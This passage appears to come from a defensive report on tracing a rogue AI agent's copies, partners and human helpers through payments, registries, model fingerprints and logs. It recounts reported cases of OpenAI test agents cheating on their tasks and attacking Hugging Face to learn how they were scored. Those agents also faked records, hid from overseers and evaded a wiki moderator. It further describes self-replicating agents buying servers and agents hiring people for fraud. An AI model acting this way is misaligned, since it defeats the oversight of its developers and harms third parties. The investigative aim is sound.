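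A copy also needs somewhere to run, so purchases of computing power deserve a close look. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that saves until it can afford to reproduce, then rents another machine and installs a copy of its own program there. Some hosting companies and model providers accept cryptocurrency, so the agent could pay them from its wallet. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents working software that does something similar. A person starts the first node, and the software then buys servers and multiplies without further help. The researchers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace, as a step before live deployment.

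Copying of this kind might appear on a ledger as a payment to a hosting company, a transfer of starting money to a new address, and then regular hosting payments from that address. A growing business could produce the same sequence. The transfer is probably the most useful sign of copying, because a business that only wanted more servers could pay for them from its existing wallet.

Payee A's $900 a week would cover about $5.36 of server time per hour, day and night. Whether that could run a copy depends on the model. A large model with downloadable weights needs expensive graphics processors. A copy that uses a model through a company's paid interface needs only a cheap server, and most of its spending will go to the model provider.

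An investigator should therefore check what payee A buys and who else pays it. If A began paying for servers and model access right after the flagged agent's first payment, and has no other income, it looks more like a copy. A seller of data feeds would pay for servers too, but would be more likely to have other customers. Still, a supplier with only one real customer is quite plausible in this market. Of the 624 seller addresses in the x402 catalogue that had ever received a payment, half had earned less than $4 in total.

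### Looking up a payee in the agent registry

Investigators can also check whether a payee has registered as an agent. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds reviews. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work but was not yet in use when researchers first studied the system.

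Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
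| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues' summary describes the services as live, but the percentages are based on what each agent's file declares, so the share that actually works may be lower. The registry has grown quickly, and by August Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, but a registry entry is still poor evidence that payee A is a functioning business.

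The registry does not reliably show who controls an agent either. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Grouping agents by the first holder of their identity would have made thousands of separate users look like one network. Jin and colleagues add that an identity's owner and the wallet that acts for it can be different accounts.

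Linking a payment to one registered agent is harder still, because several agents may list the same wallet and others get paid through an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the work is done. Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, and in 668 of them the money had gone to the same escrow contract. They consider the link clean only if the payment goes directly to a wallet that exactly one agent lists at that moment.

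Good reviews don't help much in telling copies and partners from ordinary customers and suppliers, because a review costs a fraction of a cent on Base and the reviewer doesn't have to prove any dealings with the agent. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever made a payment of the type that x402 uses.

The share of coordinated reviewers may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers mainly for having the same first funder. They excluded smart contracts as funders but not the ordinary accounts from which exchanges often pay withdrawals, so some of the flagged reviewers may simply use the same exchange.

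The rule can also miss real groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, which the rule would have skipped. The researchers found the operator by examining the funding transactions. Each of the 80 wallets gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never did anything afterwards. Exactly eight earlier transactions appeared in 56 of the wallets. This behaviour is far more convincing evidence of a group than the funding, since it is hard to see why 80 strangers would all act this way.

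### How much each clue should change an investigator's mind

The weight of a clue depends on how often it appears among innocent parties and on how rare copies are. Bayes' rule combines the two. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured how often a flagged agent's counterparties are copies.

Suppose 1% of the accounts that flagged agents deal with are copies, and that 90% of copies share a funder with the flagged agent, compared with 5% of other accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, 90 of the 100 copies and 495 of the 9,900 others would share a funder. An account with a shared funder would therefore be a copy in only 90 of 585 cases, or about 15%, even though copies are 18 times as likely as other accounts to have one.

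Now suppose the account also returns money to that funder, as 40% of copies and 2% of the other accounts do. That leaves 36 of the 90 copies and about 10 of the 495 others, so the chance that the account is a copy rises to about 78%. That seems high enough to justify requesting an exchange's records, but weak grounds for seizing money.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If the wallet company that first funded the flagged agent also funds half of the accounts the agent deals with, a copy is only 1.8 times as likely as an ordinary customer or supplier to share that funder, and the first step would give less than 2%.

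The second clue also has to be independent of the first. A wallet company that funds new customers in batches would give them the same funder and the same starting date, so a shared date may add little once the investigator knows about the shared funder. If the date is then only twice as likely for a copy as for an ordinary customer, it raises the probability of a copy from 15% to about 27%, not to 78%.

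Clues can also lower the probability that an account is a copy. If payee A turns out to have dozens of unrelated customers, and this is five times as likely for other accounts as for copies, the probability falls from 78% to about 42%.

The same arithmetic works for partner agents, but the inputs are harder to get. A payment to a partner can be identical to a payment to a supplier. As Ling and colleagues point out, the ledger doesn't show whether anyone delivered anything in return.

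### What a model fingerprint adds

An agent's behaviour can reveal which model it runs, which payments do not. This helps identify copies, because a copy runs the same model as the original. The main complication is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions.

A website can identify a visiting agent's model just by recording what the agent does there. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tracked the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of 14 models as they looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. F1 scores, which count both missed and false identifications, ranged from 45% to 96% for individual models, compared with about 7% for guessing. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did little better than chance. Training on both raised the average score to between 74% and 81%.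 The method was much less reliable at recognising when an agent was running a model outside the training data.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attack computer systems. The researchers set up decoy services that released credentials only after the agent named its model and wrote some short texts, such as a log entry. Their method takes the first plausible name an agent gives, and uses its writing style if it gives none. On the two services that collected both names and writing samples, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Using writing style alone, it was right in 36% to 54%.

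They identified the harness separately, using details such as how long it waits for a slow reply and whether it hides passwords from the model. This worked in 92% of runs, with four harnesses to choose from.

An agent can lie about its model. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model 77% of the time, well above the earlier 36% to 54%, probably because the test used a single task and the classifier already had writing samples from all six models on that service.

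If payee A sells programming work, an investigator could hire it and test it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes LIDAR, a method that gives a coding agent pairs of tasks to test how it checks its work, recovers from failures, and handles a specification that conflicts with the tests. But according to the paper, a model can behave differently in different harnesses, and one service may route requests to several models.

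Many unrelated agents run the same popular models, so even a perfect fingerprint match would not show that payee A is a copy. For the account with a shared funder and a 15% chance of being a copy, a match raises that chance to about 38% if 30% of unrelated agents use the flagged agent's model, and to about 95% if only 1% do. A fingerprint is therefore most useful for a rare model, such as a privately modified one, although the classifier would first need samples of that model's behaviour.

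A mismatch is evidence against payee A being a copy, though the method can be wrong. It doesn't make A less likely to be a partner, since a partner agent may well run another company's model.

To connect payee A to this particular agent, investigators would need something that strangers running the same model are unlikely to have, such as the agent's wallet keys, private instructions, or memory files. Those would be on the machine running payee A. The payments may show which hosting company owns that machine, and investigators would then have to ask the company for access.

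## Agent networks that cooperate without paying each other

Tracing money finds an agent's partners only if money passes between them. Agents can also help each other for free, as they did in the two best-documented networks of AI agents, both discovered in 2026. One network broke into Hugging Face, and the other posted on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents made up both networks and cooperated by leaving messages for each other. No investigator has reported a payment from one agent to another.

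### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The fullest account of the first network is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a task and a computing budget, and meant them to work alone. Roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks in this test are impossible to solve as intended, and many agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed that they could leave notes for each other on an internal system they all used.

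On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on the same board, and after six hours, 76 had. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Much of this growth came from OpenAI, which launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the network didn't need to buy servers or start copies to grow.

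About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task joined. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI withheld part of its name. PHASEONE10841, which had much less of its computing budget left, sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. A person taking over the work would normally be paid, but the only record of this handover is a set of messages.

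PHASEONE[big] then directed hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. But it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. An agent called JAN183411 became one of the main coordinators there, so an investigator who had found only PHASEONE[big] would have missed the leadership of the most damaging project.

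Other agents with identical tasks also teamed up and called each other exact duplicates. They are the closest equivalent here to copies of a flagged agent. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. A model fingerprint probably would not have distinguished them from agents that never joined the board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored their tests. On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, and roughly 700 joined in total. Some agents made sacrifices to help. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. An agent that gives something up for another is therefore not necessarily being paid.

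According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents in the network considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended.

### How the investigators rebuilt the membership

Wijk and colleagues worked from two sets of records supplied by OpenAI. The first was a copy of the message board, in which they identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching its logs for traces of the board.

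The investigators then matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them, which also let them identify agents that read the board without posting. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

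The names on the messages were not enough to identify the senders. Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project until their third visit to OpenAI, but it was usually the name of one agent. Agents also had trouble with impersonation on the board and eventually developed a way to sign their messages cryptographically.

The investigators are open about the weaknesses of their reconstruction:

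- **Other channels.** Agents also used smaller boards and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the internal system, but the investigators did not check this carefully.
- **False records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain actions that an agent had faked. Those the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and they cannot rule out better fakes.
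- **Reliance on AI.** There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made errors that took some time to catch. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not exclude that it had misled them.
- **Scope.** OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. Message boards that agents had used since May were out of scope, as was anything after 13 July.

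The work took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided for free. That amount is ten times what the flagged agent in the running example holds. An outside investigator could not have done the work without OpenAI's logs.

### How outsiders found the German wiki

Four independent researchers found the second network without access to any company's logs. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open internet for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to suggest kinds of websites that agents might be able to write to, and investigated its suggestions.

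The search led the researchers to DseWiki, a site for German programmers that had received about ten edits in the previous twenty years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Agents began posting there on 24 May. They were working on web research questions, apparently against a time limit, and left each other answers. The researchers collected about 18,000 posts, most of them from DseWiki. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names.

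The number of agents could be lower, because one agent may have used several names, or higher, because agents that only read the wiki left no name. The Hugging Face investigators could use transcripts to resolve this, but the wiki researchers had none.

They attributed the posts to OpenAI from circumstantial evidence. Gulf News reports that around half the names seemed to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and that server information linked much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Neither clue is strong on its own, since an agent can call itself anything and Azure has many customers. OpenAI confirmed the attribution on 5 September in a statement that describes the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement.

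Once the researchers had published the posts, other people could use them to find more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. A volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not connected most of the sites to any company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*, mentions a high-school chemistry wiki with nearly 30 edits and some text-sharing sites with over 100 messages.

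Searching for repeated phrases is like tracing payments outward from a known address, and it can create similar false links. Two agents that run the same model may choose the same odd wording even if they have never been in contact.

Agents from one company can also use the same website without cooperating there. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems and found edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, had kept notes about their tasks in a public tool that Wikimedia hosts. But Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Wikimedia found no evidence that agents used its systems to coordinate.

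It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. Similar models may also make similar choices. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, for examples of suitable sites, it ranked the software behind DseWiki second among wikis. In either case, the agents could have found each other without a common contact whom an investigator could trace.

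### Deletions, backup copies and a sudden stop

A human moderator of DseWiki noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Gulf News reports that for five days the administrator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Agents also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time.

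On 19 June, one agent posted a warning that the deletions seemed to be going in alphabetical order. Agents began backing up their pages under names that started with "ZZZ", so that the administrator would reach the copies last. The administrator only wanted a clean website, but an investigator who froze a network's wallets one by one, in an order its members could guess, would run a similar risk.

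The agents in the Hugging Face attack started their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the habit came from the wiki. Nolan reports that researchers consider the wiki and Hugging Face swarms separate. Both could be right, since a model might pick up a habit in training and keep it in later runs, but nobody outside OpenAI has the records to check.

The researchers' data show visits to the wiki on 21 June from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the agents' edits stopped a day later. The German report *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* says the researchers suspect that OpenAI intervened. Mowshowitz treats the visits as evidence that the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack.

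The visits are fairly good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had seen the wiki by then, though an address identifies a network rather than a person. They are weaker evidence of why the edits stopped, because the agents' run may have ended anyway. The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* notes that the researchers could not tell whether the tasks were for training or evaluation.

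During the Hugging Face attack, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI detected anything suspicious. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs, but they don't know why. A network can therefore stop all at once without anyone having discovered it.

Two other facts fit either explanation. Agents returned to the wiki for a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, so whatever happened in June did not keep them away permanently. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) that OpenAI's officials had known about the incident for weeks before it became public in September, but that does not establish what they knew in June. OpenAI did not explain the stop in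 its September statement.

### Why it matters who pays for the servers

If investigators had traced the money during the Hugging Face attack, they would have found OpenAI paying for its own computing. They could not have used those bills to tell the 1,200 agents on the board from the tens of thousands launched alongside them. The agents also used login credentials that other people had left exposed, and a machine belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Any charges for those would have gone to their owners.

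By contrast, a flagged agent that rents its own servers has to pay somebody. Those payments could reveal more or less of its network, depending on how the other members cover their costs.

| Who pays for the computing | What payments could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One employer, for all the instances | The employer's bills | Which instances work together |
| Several employers, each for its own agent | Separate bills with nothing in common | The whole partnership |
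| The owner of a stolen account or key | Charges the owner cannot explain | Who ran them up |
| The agents, with starting money from one of them | The starting money, then payments to hosting companies | Helpers that never needed money |
| The agents, each from its own income | Payments to hosting companies from separate wallets | The connection between the wallets |

Even in the fourth case, the best one for an investigator, the useful link may be a single transfer at the start. After that, each copy pays its own hosting company, and the copies could exchange messages every hour for a year without paying each other again.

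Suppose the flagged agent in the running example works with 20 others. Eight rent servers with money it gave them. The other twelve run on their employers' accounts and swap notes with it on a public website. Tracing its payments perfectly would find only the eight. Watching the wallet for another six weeks would not reveal any of the twelve unless the agent started paying them, so a month without new payees would not show whether they exist.

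To find those twelve, investigators need records of communication, such as the developer's logs or the agent's public posts. If the agent communicates privately from a rented server, the hosting company it pays may have records of which other machines and websites the server contacts. Some of those contacts could lead to partners the agent has never paid.

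## People who are paid by the agent or lend it their names

A software agent cannot show its face to a bank, sign for a parcel or give a fingerprint, so it needs a person to do these things. Some of these people know what they are helping with, while others did a paid job for a client without thinking further about it.

| Role | What the person knows | Payments to expect | Where to find the name |
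|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who thinks the client is human | Only the task | One or a few payments at a normal price | Freelance platform, invoice, or the exchange where the worker cashes out |
| Worker who knows the client is an AI | That software is hiring, but not that anyone has flagged it | The same | The same |
| Money mule, who receives funds and passes them on | Anything from nothing to everything | Money in, most of it out again soon after, a small remainder | Bank or exchange |
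| Front | That someone else is using their name | A flat fee, or a cut of money from third parties | Identity documents at a bank, exchange or cloud provider; company register |
| Knowing accomplice | What the agent is doing and that it is not allowed | Repeated payments or a share of the proceeds | Any of the above, but the proof of knowledge is in messages |
| Person who deployed the agent | That the agent exists, though perhaps not what it now does | The wallet's first funding, bills for the model and servers, perhaps withdrawals | Model provider, cloud provider, payment card |

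Investigators can't tell the first two roles apart from payments, and knowing that the client is an AI does not make the work wrong. They also can't reliably tell from payments whether a mule believes a cover story.

Fronts are easy to miss because the agent may never pay them. If a customer or victim pays into the front's bank account, the front can keep a cut and forward the rest to the agent's wallet. The front then appears on the ledger as a source of money, so an investigator in the running example who looks only at payees A, B and C would not find the front.

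### Hiring people through RentAHuman

The best data on agents hiring people comes from RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can post tasks for human workers. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary in JURIST, reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up and that the tasks include checking whether a shop exists and watering a tree.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Software sent 99 of them (32.7%) directly to the site, 52 with an access key for the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The other 204 came through the ordinary web page.

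Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic posting, since a bot can also operate a web browser. The share posted by autonomous agents could be lower, because a person can use an access key or tell an agent exactly what to post. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is good evidence that software did the posting but doesn't show who wanted the tasks done.

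In one example, an agent called Clawdia posted a task that both of Mehta and Deshkumar's coders marked as relevant to security. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same post, in which the agent asks for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. David got the drink that the agent requested.

They sorted the abusive tasks into six kinds:

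| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating batches of email accounts |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public institution to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with up to 500 workers wanted |
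| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Getting past a login check |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link and passing its identity check |

The study's main price figure, a median of $25 per worker, covers nearly all the tasks on the site, including the harmless ones, but excludes two joke offers of about $1 million.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. Their seven rules cover signs such as requests to create accounts, requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, and large numbers of workers wanted at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, including all 51 that the researchers had labelled as abusive and one that they had labelled as harmless.

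That result is probably close to a best case. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks. They added two borderline tasks to the abuse count only after the rules had flagged them, and they did not count obvious spam as a false positive. The counts also don't quite match, since the six kinds add up to 35 tasks, not 51. A poster who knew the rules could also reword a task to avoid them.

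The site's records may be more useful to an investigator than the screening. Worker profiles include crypto wallet addresses, so if payee C's address appears in one, C is probably someone who does small jobs for agents. The lawyer writing for JURIST found that the site pays out through ordinary card and bank transfers, so a payment company should know the worker's name. Payee B's $6,000 looks less like pay for a task from this site, where the highest serious offer was $1,000 per worker. The offer that came closest to recruiting people as fronts was $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial platform, and it drew 35 applications.

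Some helpers may not appear in the payments. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded as hired. An agent could get many small tasks done this way without paying, and only the site's application records would show who did them.

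Workers also had little chance of knowing who had hired them. The site listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. A worker could honestly have believed the client was a person, even though the site exists for AI agents.

### The Americans who fronted for North Korean IT workers

The closest human precedent for tracing the people who front for an agent is a series of US cases about North Korean IT workers. They get remote jobs at American companies under false names, and the North Korean government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what they earn, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Like an agent, they can work from anywhere but need somebody in the United States to receive a company laptop, pass an identity check and hold a bank account.

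| Defendants | What they provided | Money the scheme brought in | What the helpers received | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own names, addresses and bank accounts in their names | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 (about 5%) | 12 months for Travis |
| Chapman | A house full of laptops and bank accounts for wages | Over $17 million | $176,850 (about 1%) | 102 months |
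| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Shell companies, their accounts and laptop hosting | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six helpers (up to 14%) | 108 and 92 months |

The first case is the best model for a front who lends a real name. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes how the three men let overseas workers write CVs in their names, pass vetting that included fingerprinting and drug tests, and open bank accounts. Employers paid salaries into those accounts, and most of the money then went abroad. Following the salaries would have led to a bank account in the front's real name. An investigator who starts from an agent's wallet would have to work in the other direction, from the wallet to an exchange and then to the bank.

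The fronts kept little of the money, but their forfeiture orders of $193,265, $409,876 and $681,926 add up to about the whole $1.28 million. Phagnasay, who earned at least $3,450, received the largest order, for almost 200 times that amount.

In Christina Chapman's case, the names on the payroll were useless for finding the helpers, because they belonged to 68 people whose identities the scheme had used, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The bank accounts were more useful, because employers had deposited wages in Chapman's accounts, and she sent the money overseas. The search of her home showed the scheme more clearly than any payment record would have. Agents found more than 90 laptops there, with notes matching them to companies and borrowed identities.

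A joint government alert now lists a mismatch between the worker's name and the account holder's name as a warning sign. The alert, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), is on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, not the cryptocurrency research group with the same initials behind the survey described earlier). According to the alert, the worker usually gives the employer a third party's bank account, and the third party forwards the money to a foreign account and keeps part of it as a fee. Other warning signs include several accounts opened with the same identity document and frequent changes to an account's bank details.

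Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang used companies instead of personal names. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that these companies had no employees or operations, but their accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. Such a front company is fairly easy to check, because a real business would have staff, premises or customers.

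Some payees supply other people's names. Oleksandr Didenko received 60 months in prison for a scheme that stole Americans' identities and sold them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. If payee B sold the agent a stolen identity, the person named on the cloud account would have nothing to do with the $6,000.

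Smaller operators have gone to prison too. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026) reports that Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who both hosted laptops, were each sentenced to 18 months in separate cases. Prince worked through a company called Taggcar, and employers paid more than $943,000 in salaries to workers tied to the scheme.

The networks also include people who may know very little about the scheme. An FBI advisory quoted in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes North Koreans who get a job and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. In the United States, the recruiters look for people under financial stress and often pose as East Asians who need a temporary US presence or as Eastern Europeans displaced by war.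 A language model could easily write such a story for each person it approached.

The comparison is limited because employers had shipped laptops to the helpers' homes, which gave investigators addresses to search and equipment to seize. An agent that rents its own servers needs no such equipment. The people who lend it their names might each pass one identity check and have no further contact with it.

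### What a helper has to know to be guilty

An agent can divide a crime into jobs that look harmless. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent told to learn a person's daily routine. One worker confirms when somebody leaves a building, another photographs a second address, and another notes which car is parked outside a third address. Only the agent and whoever instructed it have all of this information.

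Krook examines who would be liable for crimes like this, mainly under UK law. A person who helps with a crime is liable only if they "know the essential matters" that make it one, a test from the 1950 case *Johnson v Youden*. Somebody who doesn't know can be an innocent agent, whom the law treats as the tool of the person behind the crime. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

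With an AI in the husband's place, nobody at that level can be convicted. The next person who might be convicted is whoever deployed the agent, but that person may have asked only for something legal. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme with hired helpers.

Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each (user, agent, developer and helper). Only one of the 20 combinations, a user who asks for the crime, brings clear liability. Liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten others, and Krook finds none in the remaining nine. The gap in liability is smaller than this count suggests, because five of the nine involve the agent itself, which no court could punish anyway. The helper's liability depends on knowledge in every scenario, and a helper who suspects a crime but avoids asking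 may count as knowing.

The North Korean cases suggest that the legal gap is narrower still for fronts. Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*), but she still pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. She had forged payroll checks and helped workers pose as other people, which was dishonest whoever the client was. Similarly, a front who lets an agent pass a bank's identity check in the front's name knows that the bank is being misled, even if the front thinks the client is human. The gap matters much more for people who only photographed a building.

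These cases are weaker precedents than they look. All six defendants in the table pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what they knew. Most of the charges were for conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two people. A front who has dealt only with an AI may have nobody to conspire with, so prosecutors would probably have to charge the fraud itself. Krook relies on the rule that a helper can be guilty even if the main offender is not, but courts developed that rule for human offenders, and it is unclear how it would apply if the only other offender were software. For the United States, Just Security notes that liability for helping with a crime generally requires specific intent to further it, which is difficult to show for someone who knows only part of the scheme.

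Krook's paper appears to have drawn no published reply so far, although Krook invited counterexamples in a post called *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*. The paper *Operational Agency* (2026) raises the related concern that blame may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. Its example is a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test car, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

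Krook expects similar pressure on hired helpers when the agent's user is unknown, because the helpers may be the only people the police can identify. Yet Krook proposes strict liability for helpers where a risk is common knowledge, and suggests that courts may come to expect them to take reasonable care with AI clients. Expecting someone to ask questions before accepting a huge transfer seems fair, but strict liability for small errands would be much harsher, since a worker on RentAHuman often couldn't find out who the client was or what the errand was for.

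The person who deployed the agent is in a better position to find out. Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal. Under English law, the keeper of such an animal is liable for the harm it does if they knew it was dangerous. If the law treated agents this way, a warning that an agent had been flagged could make its deployer responsible for what it did next. Investigators who watch the agent in secret give no such warning, so the deployer could truthfully say that nobody had told them.

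### Before acting against a person

The name on an account can belong to a victim. The schemes run by Chapman and the Wangs together used almost 150 borrowed or stolen identities but had only a handful of known American helpers, so an investigator who treated every name on the payroll as a suspect would usually have been wrong.

Gerut reports that some of these victims had false tax debts in their names and that one could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number. A frozen bank account would have harmed them further. Innocent payees face a similar risk when a taint rule marks their savings along with the agent's payment.

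Publicity can harm people even if they are not charged. In the case Greig describes, two men were arrested, but large parts of the indictment concern a third man, whom prosecutors named and did not charge. They didn't explain why. The allegations against him are now public, and he has no trial at which to answer them.

In these cases, the best evidence that people knew about the scheme was what they did rather than what they received. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in it, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. Chapman forged payroll checks and deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned of the FBI's search. The deletion is weaker evidence, because a frightened person may delete messages without having understood the scheme.

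The evidence required should rise with the harm a mistake would do. No court or agency has set the following thresholds, but they would be reasonable for a flagged agent's payees:

| Step | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|
| Read the payee's public transactions | A payment to or from the agent |
| Seek the payee's records from an exchange or platform | A pattern that ordinary work explains poorly, such as forwarding most of the money |
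| Question the person | Some confirmation that this person controls the account and is not an identity-theft victim |
| Seek a freeze | Evidence that the money still belongs to the agent or its victims, limited to that amount |
| Accuse or publicly name the person | Proof that the person knew of a particular lie or crime, such as messages, false statements to a bank, or instructions to hide the client |

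Investigators also need the legal power to take these steps, and a bank may have to act sooner under its own rules. But a payment alone should never be enough to justify the last step.

Suppose the cloud provider's records show that the agent's account is in payee B's name. B could be a front, a freelancer who set up the account as part of a normal job, or someone whose identity the agent bought. If the $6,000 went to an exchange account that B has used for years, the agent is less likely to have bought B's identity. An invoice and a working website would suggest that B is a freelancer. A message asking B to tell the provider that only B would use the account would suggest that B is a front, especially if B complied. Investigators could ask B, but B might warn the agent.

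## Marked funds and decoy resources

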